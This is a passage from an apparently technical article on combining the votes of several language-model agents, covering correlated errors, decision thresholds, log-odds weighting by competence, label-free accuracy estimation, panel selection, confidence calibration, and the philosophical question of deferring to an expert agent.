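Once $W$ has a fixed value $w$, the remaining randomness is separate for each agent. The agents are then independent, and each is right with probability

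$$q(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,w}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

A very large majority is right if $q(w)$ is above one half and wrong if it is below. The dividing line is at $w = \Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho}$, so the error rate of an infinitely large majority is the probability that $W$ exceeds this value:

$$\varepsilon^{\infty} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

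For $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 0.842 and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is 0.775. Their ratio is 1.087, and $\Phi(-1.087)$ is 0.139. A committee of unlimited size whose agents are each right 80% of the time is therefore right about 86% of the time. Five such agents are right 84% of the time, so most of the gain comes from the first few agents. Five independent agents would be right 94% of the time.

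This table shows the accuracy of an unlimited majority for other values.

| One agent's accuracy | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 66% | 63% | 61% |
| 70% | 88% | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| 80% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98% | 95% | 92% |

The limit agrees with the earlier finding that a vote among very many agents is right on exactly the questions that a single agent gets right more often than wrong. The one-factor model adds an assumption about how difficulty varies between questions, so the limit can be calculated from two numbers.

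### Latent and plain correlation

In this model, $\rho$ is the latent correlation, the one between the agents' hidden scores. It is usually larger than $r$, the plain correlation between whether one agent's answer is right and whether another's is. With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, two agents are both wrong on 9.9% of proposals, compared with 4% if they were independent. Dividing the excess by $p(1-p)$ gives an $r$ of (0.099 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.37.

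The formula for the effective number of votes needs the plain correlation, which makes nine of these agents worth 2.3 votes. Using the latent correlation of 0.6 would give 1.6. The opposite mistake, using the plain correlation where the latent one is needed, can be worse. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports this mistake in an earlier version of its analysis. All 67 models in that study failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With the plain correlation of 0.53, the one-factor model predicted that all the models would fail on only 0.16% of problems, about 32 times too few. With the correct latent correlation of 0.78, it predicted 2.1%.

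Even the corrected prediction is about 2.5 times too low. Chen proves that, for three or more agents, individual accuracies and pairwise correlations do not determine how often the whole group fails. The two models above show a similar problem for majority votes. If agents are right 80% of the time and have a plain correlation of 0.37, the majority vote of a very large group is right 80% of the time if they follow a leader, and 86% of the time in Li and Hai's model. In Chen's data, the extra failures fit a group of problems that every model gets wrong, which a smoothly varying factor does not reproduce, but this evidence rests on few such problems.

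A vote cannot select an answer that no model gave, so a builder should use questions with known answers to count how often every model is wrong. That count depends on the form of the question. When Chen put 79 graduate-level science questions to the models in multiple-choice form, each question got a correct answer from at least one model. Without the options, there were ten that no model answered correctly. Lucky guesses among the four options probably explain part of the difference.

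### Measurements from 28 models

To estimate these correlations for current models, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 of them. Twenty were open-weight models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The other eight, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ran through their providers' services with reasoning switched off. There were four screening tasks with known answers:

- deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim (400 items)
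- checking worked solutions to school mathematics problems, half of them with a planted error (400)
- reviewing short programs, 157 of which had a bug (357)
- telling a true answer from a common misconception (400)

Each model voted on every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7.

Samples from the same model were almost perfectly correlated, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority of three such samples was hardly better than one. Between open-weight models of different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, with most pairs between 0.24 and 0.85. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote would be right at most about 96% of the time at a correlation of 0.24 and 82% at 0.85, however many agents vote.

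The estimates leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything on a task, because their latent correlations cannot be measured reliably. This excluded many small models on the mathematics and programming tasks.

The models also had to reply with a single word. When 11 of the open-weight models reasoned before answering, their average correlation on bad items fell by 0.13 to 0.36 across all four tasks, although the fall on mathematics could be due to chance. The eight models run by providers showed no clear change. Kohli found the opposite among the nine judges, whose plain correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 when they reasoned step by step. Asking agents to reason is therefore not a dependable way to make them more independent.

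### Thresholds other than a majority

A committee that screens proposals does not have to accept whatever a majority approves. It can require any number of approvals, from one to all $n$. Requiring unanimity keeps out more bad proposals but also rejects more good ones, while accepting on a single approval does the reverse. The best threshold depends on which mistake is more expensive. For a rule that requires $k$ approvals, Li and Hai define the expected loss as

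$$R_k = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa \,\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad}),$$

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{share of bad proposals} \times \text{cost of accepting one}}{\text{share of good proposals} \times \text{cost of rejecting one}}.$$

If a fifth of all code changes are bad, and accepting a bad one does 40 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, $\kappa$ is (0.2 × 40)/(0.8 × 1), or 10.

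Raising the threshold from $k$ to $k+1$ changes the decision only for proposals with exactly $k$ approvals. It reduces the loss if good proposals get exactly $k$ approvals less than $\kappa$ times as often as bad ones do. The next table gives this ratio for five agents that are right 80% of the time on both kinds of proposal.

| Approvals | Ratio if the agents are independent | Ratio at a latent correlation of 0.6 |
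|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 64 | 3.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 1,024 | 15 |

When $\kappa$ is 1, three approvals are enough in both columns. When it is 10, independent agents need four approvals and the correlated ones need all five. At 20, even a unanimous vote of the correlated agents would not justify accepting the proposal.

To test the method, Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half the items, used them to choose thresholds, and measured the loss on the other half. They varied $\kappa$ from one quarter to 4 and multiplied the losses by 100, so that rejecting everything would score 100. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold to suit the costs, while assuming that the agents were independent, reduced it to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account reduced it to 50.77.

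About 82% of the improvement came from taking the costs into account and 18% from modelling the correlations, even though the two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases. A builder can get most of the benefit by measuring how often each agent wrongly approves and wrongly rejects, which takes much less data than estimating every pairwise correlation. Using both steps to choose the threshold reduced the loss by only 2% when all the votes came from one model, but by 20% when the committee included different models.

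Enlarging the committee from three models to 25 reduced the average loss on three of the tasks, for example from 0.245 to 0.194 on checking claims against evidence. But it increased the loss on mathematics, where many of the small models did little better than chance.

### When mixing model families helps

Any other model is likely to be a more independent second voter than another sample of the same model. But whether two different models belong to the same family is a poor guide to how much their errors overlap. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, Claude Opus 4.5 was in the same group as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is similarly accurate, and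 not with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Li and Hai's data, models of the same family were less correlated on bad items than models of different families, but the difference was no longer clear after adjustment for task and capability.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a plain correlation $r$ between their errors, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

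$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent models would have by chance, and lowering the correlation does not reduce it. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. They share an error on 9.8% of those claims at a correlation of 0.36, and on 8.2% at 0.26. Reducing each model's error rate from 20% to 17.5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce shared errors by about the same amount.

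Gorbett and colleagues measured these two average correlations, within and across families, among 15 open-weight models. They took the verdicts from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, not from written answers. With one type of classifier, the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, so mixing families slightly increased the rate.

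The competence of the members often matters more than their diversity. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that the average trio's vote scored ten percentage points below its best member on a hard set of questions and two points below on an easier one. When the models in a group were similarly accurate (74% to 86.5%), three votes from different models beat three samples of the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. The different models had a plain correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated samples. On competition mathematics, where the different models were more correlated, the advantage was two points and could have been due to chance.

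A mixed panel is therefore most promising when its members are about equally competent and a test on questions with known answers shows that they fail on different ones. Another approach is to keep the panel and give less weight to members whose errors overlap. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), a panel of three judges was more accurate with weights that reflected both overlap and competence than with a majority vote. Kohli found that weights based on correlations were unstable, doing better than a majority vote on one data set and worse on another.

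### What agreement is worth as evidence

If five independent agents that are each right 80% of the time all approve a proposal, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of 1,024. At a latent correlation of 0.6, the factor is only 15, about the same as when two independent agents agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Agreement was still informative, because the panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

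A unanimous vote can even be weaker evidence than a nearly unanimous one if the agents' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Li and Hai give an example with nine agents that each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, in which nine approvals are weaker evidence for a proposal than eight. When the agents judge good proposals fairly independently, at least one usually rejects a good one. A bad proposal that misleads one agent tends to mislead them all, so unanimous approval suggests a shared mistake.

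Agreement among samples of one model is even weaker evidence that an answer is right. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, gave less consistent answers but was no less accurate. When it reasoned step by step, its high-agreement answers were wrong only 28% of the time. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so agreement between models from different providers does not rule out a shared mistake.

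Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they have made the same error. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for the rate of shared errors, because the check misses cases where both models give consistent but wrong answers, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

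Too little disagreement can also be a warning. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits to how often independent advisers of the same accuracy would split. If the panel splits much less often, and neither easy questions nor unequal accuracy explains it, its members are probably not independent. The comparison requires a separate estimate of accuracy, because the rate of splits isn't enough to determine it. On yes-or-no questions, independent advisers that are right 30% of the time split exactly as often as those that are right 70% of the time.

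## Weighting votes by competence

In a plain vote, four agents that are each right 60% of the time can overrule one that is right 90% of the time. Weighting the votes can prevent this if the weights reflect how accurate the agents are. When the agents are independent and there are two equally likely options, a short calculation gives the best weights.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose that the agents in a set $Y$ answer yes and those in a set $N$ answer no. Agent $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. If yes is correct, everyone in $Y$ is right and everyone in $N$ is wrong, so this pattern of answers has probability $\prod_{i\in Y} p_i \prod_{j\in N}(1-p_j)$. If no is correct, the probability is $\prod_{i\in Y}(1-p_i)\prod_{j\in N}p_j$. Because yes and no were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule makes the odds on yes the ratio of the two:

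$$\frac{\Pr(\text{yes is correct})}{\Pr(\text{no is correct})}=\frac{\prod_{i\in Y} p_i/(1-p_i)}{\prod_{j\in N} p_j/(1-p_j)}.$$

The group should answer yes if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i\in Y}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} > \sum_{j\in N}\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

Each agent's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. No other rule is more accurate, because this one picks the option more likely to be right for every combination of answers. The result appears in Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and in Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

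| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight (natural log) | Equivalent number of 60% agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

The weights rise much faster than accuracy does. A builder who used the accuracies as weights would give agent A 0.9 and the other four 0.6 each. A and one supporter would have 1.5 against 1.8 for the other three, so every decision would be the same as in a plain majority vote.

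An agent that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its answer counts for the opposite side. An agent that gives no answer adds nothing to either side, as *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) shows for agents that skip questions at random. If one option is more likely than the other from the start, its log-odds are added to the sum too. For example, when 80% of proposals are good, this has the same effect as adding an agent with 80% accuracy that always votes to approve.

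Although an agent's weight depends only on its own competence, its influence also depends on who else is voting. Shapley and Grofman consider three voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The third outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to follow the third. If the first voter improves to 65%, the first two together outweigh the third, and the best rule becomes a simple majority vote.

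### Solving the running example

In the running example, A's odds of being right are 9 and those of each other agent are 1.5. If A answers yes and the other four answer no, the odds on yes are 9/1.5⁴, or 1.78, so A is right 64% of the time. A's answer is even more likely to be right if any of the others agree with it. The best rule is therefore to always use A's answer, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a majority vote. The other four agents never change the decision, but their votes show how much to trust it, since A is right 98% of the time when all four agree with it.

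Suppose A's accuracy $p$ varies while the others stay at 60%. A outweighs all four if $p/(1-p)$ exceeds 1.5⁴, which means $p$ is above about 0.835. A and one supporter outweigh the other three if $p/(1-p)$ exceeds 1.5², which means $p$ is above about 0.69. With two supporters, A's side always wins. Plain majority is therefore optimal up to about 0.69, and following A alone is optimal above about 0.835. In between, the group should follow A unless all four others disagree.

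| A's accuracy | Plain majority | A, unless all four disagree | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 76.3% | 75.0% |
| 80% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 78.6% | 89.0% | 90.0% |

Majority voting and following one expert are the two extremes of weighted voting. Nearly equal weights produce a majority vote, while an agent whose weight exceeds all the others combined decides every answer. Weights between these extremes are never more than 1.7 points better than the better extreme. When A is 80% accurate, the other four agents overrule it on only 4.6% of questions, and they are right on 56% of those.

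Weak agents become more useful when there are two strong ones. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The best member is right 90.0% of the time, a majority vote 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

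Many different sets of weights lead to the same decisions. If B, C, D and E have one vote each, it makes no difference whether A has five or fifty. Rough weights are therefore often good enough, and a mistake matters only if it changes which side wins some split of the votes.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, measure the strength of a whole panel by

$$\Phi=\sum_i \left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

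and prove that the optimal rule's error rate is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$. An agent at 90% adds 0.88 to $\Phi$ and one at 60% adds 0.04, so on this measure it takes about 22 of the weaker agents to match the stronger one. The bound is too loose to forecast the accuracy of a small group. For the running example it guarantees only an error rate below 60%, and the true rate is 10%.

Adding log-odds treats every agent as a separate source of evidence, so it goes wrong when errors are correlated. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, and B, C, D and E are copies of one model that always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. Adding log-odds would let the copies overrule A whenever they disagreed, so the group would be right only 60% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping such voters into blocs and giving each bloc the weight of a single voter with the bloc's accuracy. The four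 copies would then count as one agent, and A would outweigh them.

### More than two options

For questions with $K$ options, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the weight

$$w_i=\log\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The fraction is an agent's chance of giving the correct answer divided by its chance of giving any particular wrong one. The formula assumes that agents are independent and that an agent that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

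This changes the solution to the running example. With four options, an agent that is right 60% of the time gives each wrong answer 13.3% of the time, so its ratio is 4.5. A's ratio is 27. A alone still outweighs two agents that agree with each other (4.5² is about 20), but not three (4.5³ is about 91). The best weighted vote is right 92.8% of the time, so the weaker agents now improve on A. Independent agents rarely make the same mistake when there are three wrong options, so their agreement is stronger evidence than on a yes-or-no question.

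Real models gain less from this because they often choose the same wrong option, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found. Ai and colleagues shuffle the option labels to spread each agent's errors evenly over the letters, but two models can still choose the same plausible wrong answer.

### Knowing the ranking but not the accuracies

Builders may know which agent is stronger without knowing by how much. In *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, Berend and Sapir (2006) ask which simple rule is more likely to be optimal in that case. They report simulations by Nitzan and Paroush in which each of five agents has a competence drawn at random between 50% and 100%. Following the best agent was optimal in 19.9% of cases, and a plain majority vote in 2.2%. Intermediate rules were optimal in the rest, and the one most often optimal, at 22.9%, gives the best agent two votes, the next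 three one vote each and the weakest none. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) also finds that following the best agent is much more likely to be optimal than a majority vote, especially in large panels.

But Berend and Sapir warn that the rule more likely to be optimal is not necessarily the more accurate one. With five agents, a majority vote is optimal only if the three weakest together outweigh the two strongest, but a majority vote that fails this test can still be right on most questions. With competences drawn as in the simulations, the best of five agents is right 91.7% of the time on average, and a majority vote 89.6%. With eleven agents, the majority is slightly more accurate than the best agent, at 96.6% against 95.8%, even though it is the optimal rule in fewer than one case in 100,000.

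The comparison also depends on how competence is distributed. Berend and Sapir prove that, as the panel grows, the probability that the expert rule is optimal can approach 100% for one distribution and fall to zero arbitrarily fast for another. A ranking alone is therefore a weak basis for choosing a rule, and a builder also needs at least a rough idea of how much the agents differ in competence.

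### Estimating accuracy from labelled questions

The obvious way to measure those gaps is to test each agent on questions with known answers and put its score into the log-odds formula. This can fail badly when there are few questions. An agent that gets every question right receives infinite weight, so it outvotes all the others. On a five-question test, an agent with 60% accuracy gets a perfect score 7.8% of the time. In the running example, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the four weaker agents gets a perfect score.

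Berend and Kontorovich point out that when builders have to estimate the agents' competences, no single rule is best for all possible true values. If each agent has given a fair number of both correct and incorrect answers, the log-odds of the test scores are close to the ideal weights. A highly accurate agent makes few mistakes, so it needs a longer test than a mediocre one. For very short tests, they analyse a more cautious weight, the score minus one half, which cannot become infinite but cannot take full advantage of an outstanding agent. With perfectly measured scores, this rule would give A a weight of 0.4 and the other four agents 0.1 each, so A would only tie with the four if they all opposed it.

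Another remedy is to start every agent with one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake. The Bayesian version of the log-odds rule in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) is equivalent to this. It gives an agent with $c$ correct answers out of $n$ the weight $\log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}$. A score of five out of five then counts as an accuracy of 86%, and ten out of ten as 92%.

A wrong estimate lowers the group's accuracy only if it changes which side wins a split vote. Suppose A scores 80% on a test when its true accuracy is 90%, and the other four agents each score 65% when theirs is 60%. The group then overrules A only when all four oppose it, and the group's accuracy falls from 90% to 89.0%. But if A scores 80% and the others score 70%, the weighted vote always gives the same result as a plain majority vote, and accuracy falls to 78.6%. With 100 test questions, the standard error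 is about 3 points for A and 5 points for each of the others, so errors as large as those in the second case are unlikely.

If the system receives feedback on whether its answers were right, it can keep adjusting the weights during use. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, design algorithms for this that look for the best committee or the best set of voting weights, whereas some older methods of learning from feedback converge on the best single expert.

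### Where weighting has something to gain

Weighting can help only if the agents differ. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families and 12 sets of questions, which made 60 combinations. In each combination, one model answered every question under eight different prompts, which asked it, for example, to solve a problem by algebra or by estimation. The voters were therefore the same model under different prompts, some of which worked better than others. A weighted vote gave each prompt a weight based on its accuracy.

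Weighting raised accuracy over a plain majority vote by an average of 4.4 points in the seven combinations where the prompts differed a lot in accuracy, and by 1.1 points in the other 53. In those seven, the standard deviation was more than 22.5% of the average accuracy, or about 11 points if the average is 50%. When Yu and colleagues sampled repeatedly with one prompt, so that all the voters were equally competent, weighting changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.8 points.

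All these gains are probably overestimates. Yu and colleagues measured the prompts' accuracies on the same questions they used to score the vote, so the weights could partly reflect luck on those questions. They call the result an optimistic estimate and say that real use would require separate questions for setting the weights. With separate questions, a gain of one point when the voters barely differ could well disappear.

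### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When there are no labelled questions, the agents' patterns of agreement can take their place. If agents $i$ and $j$ answer yes-or-no questions independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The share of questions on which they agree, $a_{ij}$, therefore satisfies

$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

Three agents give three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies without knowing any of the correct answers, provided each agent does better than chance. In the running example, A agrees with B on 58% of questions and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. Then $(2p_A-1)^2$ is 0.16 × 0.16/0.04, or 0.64, which gives $p_A$ = 0.9.

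Ai and colleagues extend this idea to more agents and options in a paper that first appeared in October 2025. For each pair of models, they record how often one gives each answer when the other gives a particular answer. One of their methods searches for the accuracies that best reproduce these frequencies, then converts those accuracies into log-odds weights. Another forms a provisional group answer to every question, then scores each model by how often it matches that answer.

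The provisional answers come from a rule called inverse surprising popularity. For each option, it counts the votes and subtracts the number that would be expected if the other agents had answered differently. Votes from agents whose answers are correlated therefore count for more. Suppose four agents answer a yes-or-no question, and two are always right while the other two guess. A majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time. The new rule is always right, because only the two reliable agents' answers predict each other.

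They tested these methods on three tasks: predicting which of two responses people prefer (UltraFeedback), answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health (ARMMAN). The table shows the results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, all released in 2024.

| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote without labels | Best single model |
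|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat the plain vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The method that fits accuracies beat the plain vote in 47 of 48 combinations of models and tasks. The weighted vote compares less favourably with the best single model, though Ai and colleagues point out that nobody could have identified that model without labels. On MMLU, GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the weighted vote. This should not happen if the models' errors are independent, because the other three models together easily outweigh GPT-4o under the formula.

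Results with more models also show that the weights were not ideal. A correctly weighted vote cannot become less accurate when agents join, because it can give unhelpful ones little or no weight. But when Ai and colleagues added the four weaker models in their study, their best method's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.6% on MMLU and from 73.7% to 72.4% on UltraFeedback, though it still beat a plain vote among all eight models.

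Shared errors are the most likely cause, because models can agree by making the same mistake as well as by being right. Suppose B and C are still right 60% of the time but share enough errors to agree on 70% of questions, a correlation of 0.375. The equations would then estimate accuracy at 82% for B and C and 63% for A, reversing the true order. Correlations of this size are common among real models. A builder who uses agreement to set weights should check the resulting order on at least a small set of labelled questions.

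Agents can also rate each other directly. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a vote in which judges estimate each expert's competence, convert the estimates to log-odds, and pool them into voting weights. The quality of the vote then depends on how well the judges recognise competence.

### Which agents to keep

A builder can also leave weak agents out, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero. Liu and Etesami prove that, if agents are independent and all votes count equally, the best committee consists of the most accurate agents down to some cut-off. In the running example, the best committee is A alone. Adding two of the weaker agents would lower accuracy from 90% to 79.2%.

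When agents make correlated errors, the most accurate ones may not form the best panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, February 2026) tested a method that builds a panel one model at a time. At each step, it adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. The test used 12 models and medical exam questions converted into true-or-false statements. Four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI and tended to make the same mistakes. The method chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, followed by Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

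The chosen panel had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so running five models instead of one prevented less than one error per hundred statements. A method that mainly avoided picking models with similar answers did worse. Its third pick was GPT-4.1 nano, which was right 66.8% of the time, and the panel's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

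Turkmen and colleagues looked up how often each complete pattern of answers had gone with a true statement in the past, instead of adding up log-odds. This method can account for any correlation between models, but the number of patterns doubles with each added model. With 13 models there are 8,192 patterns, and the MMLU test had only 8,000 statements for estimating them. The error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to about 17.1% with all 13. Log-odds weights would have required only 13 estimates but would have ignored the correlations.

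In a May 2026 study of models that judge which of two responses is better, Li argues for keeping weak agents. The argument is more about the panel's confidence than its choice of answer. Discarding weak judges worked well for choosing answers. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs, a majority vote of 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time. Weights proportional to accuracy raised this only to 70.7%, and log-odds weights raised it to 73.9%. The three judges that did best on a separate half of the data scored 80.3% when they voted without the rest. On RewardBench, a larger benchmark with 104 judges, log-odds weighting scored 93.6% and the top three judges scored 95.7%.

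The weighted vote of all the judges was also far too confident, as happens when a system counts correlated votes as separate evidence. After Li calibrated the probabilities, which means correcting them using labelled examples, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top three or top five judges on all four benchmarks. In principle, a weak judge can help because its disagreement marks a question as uncertain, and even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time if the system reverses its verdicts.

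However, the reported improvement is implausibly large. To average a loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench, the corrected panel would have to give the right answer a probability of about 98% on a typical question, yet before the correction it chose the right answer only 73.9% of the time. Adjusting a panel's confidence should not make it that much better at choosing. More information cannot make a perfectly calibrated system worse, but these figures are poor evidence of how much weak judges help in practice. For a builder who needs only an answer, a small panel of strong judges is the better choice based on raw accuracy.

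### Weights from stated confidence

Agents know some subjects better than others, so a fixed weight cannot reflect an agent's reliability on every question. In confidence-weighted voting, each agent estimates how likely it is to be right on the question at hand. If an agent is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the log-odds formula can use that figure directly.

Suppose A's 90% average comes from 99% accuracy on half the questions and 81% on the other half, and A can tell which half a question belongs to. At 81%, A's odds of being right are 4.3, below the other four agents' combined odds of 5.1, so the group should overrule A on those questions if all four disagree with it. This raises the group's accuracy from 90% to 90.2%. The gain would be larger if the other agents also had subjects they knew well and could say so.

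Weighting by confidence is particularly attractive when the votes are repeated samples of one model, because the samples all have the same competence and past accuracy gives no reason to weight them differently. Yu and colleagues note that methods such as CISC, which weights each chain of reasoning by a measure of the model's confidence in it, use information that average accuracy cannot capture.

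Overconfidence is dangerous when some agents are more overconfident than others. If every agent doubles its log-odds, the winner stays the same because all the weights grow by the same factor, though the group reports too high a probability. But if B claims to be 99% sure of every answer while being right 60% of the time, and the others report their accuracy correctly, B's weight is 4.6 and the other four have 3.4 between them. B then decides every question, and the group's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If every agent claims 95% on every question, the weights are equal and the result is a plain vote.

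Li notes that language models acting as judges are often overconfident. A builder can correct for this by recording how often each agent is right when it states a given level of confidence, and using that figure in place of the agent's claim. With few labelled questions, it is safer to fit a simple curve. A common one, which Li applies to the combined score of a panel, turns a stated probability $q$ into a corrected one $q'$ through

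$$\log\frac{q'}{1-q'}=a\log\frac{q}{1-q}+b.$$

A value of $a$ below 1 pulls extreme claims towards the middle, and $b$ shifts all claims up or down.

The correction cannot add information that the agent's confidence lacks. If B is equally sure of its right and wrong answers, its corrected confidence is 60% on every question, so B gets the same fixed weight that its test score would have given it. Correcting each agent separately also doesn't make the agents independent. A misleading question can make several of them confident of the same wrong answer, and adding their weights then makes the group more confident of it.

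## Handing the decision to one agent

When one agent's log-odds weight exceeds all the others combined, a weighted vote always gives that agent's answer. A designer can get the same effect without a vote by building deference into the system. The main designs differ in who decides and in how the system identifies the competent agent.

| Design | Who decides | Source of knowledge about competence |
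|---|---|---|
| Best member | The same agent on every question | Scores on an earlier test |
| Routing | One agent, which changes with the question | Scores on each subject, or the agents' confidence |
| Judge | A model or program that picks among the answers | The judge's reading of the arguments |
| Vote-passing | The agents that end up holding the votes | Each agent's view of itself and of the others |

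### Should an expert's answer replace one's own?

Suppose agent B in the running example answers no, then learns that A, which is right 90% of the time, answered yes. B could treat A's answer as one more piece of evidence, or set its own answer and reasoning aside and adopt A's. Philosophers disagree about which response to an expert is rational.

The case for setting one's own reasoning aside comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Roughly, Raz holds that an authority is justified when people better act on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends a similar view of belief. If a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an expert believes than by working it out herself, the expert's belief should replace her other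 reasons on the matter. Her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* adds that if the expert had believed the opposite, the layperson would have had reason to believe that instead.

Raz argues that someone who keeps second-guessing an expert loses the benefit of the expertise. In the running example, A and B disagree on 42% of yes-or-no questions, and A is right in six out of seven of those disagreements. If B always adopts A's answer, B is right 90% of the time. If B keeps its own answer in one disagreement out of ten, chosen at random, its accuracy falls to 87%.

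Critics reply that a layperson should weigh all the evidence, including the expert's opinion. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that replacing one's own reasons with the expert's opinion is especially hard to defend when the two agree, perhaps for the same reasons. The arithmetic supports the critics in this case. If A and B make independent errors, their shared answer is right 93% of the time, so an agent that discards its own reasons loses some information about how far to trust the answer.

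Another worry is that a person who has set her own reasons aside cannot notice when an expert is wrong, such as when a trusted doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills a day. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises the problem of experts who abuse people's trust. Defenders of replacement answer that a layperson can still use evidence from outside the subject, such as disagreement among experts, to decide whether someone still counts as an authority. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that neither always adding the expert's view to one's own reasons nor always replacing those reasons with it is a good general policy.

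The dispute matters to a designer only when it changes the answer. An agent that weighs its own evidence correctly can't do worse, on average, than one that ignores it. But when B weighs its evidence correctly against A's, it always chooses A's answer. B could improve on A only by recognising particular disagreements in which B is more likely than not to be right.

### One agent for every question, or one for each subject

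The highest score on a test may be partly due to luck. If five agents are each right 75% of the time, the highest of their scores on a 100-question test will average about 80%. A single score also doesn't show how an agent's accuracy varies by subject.

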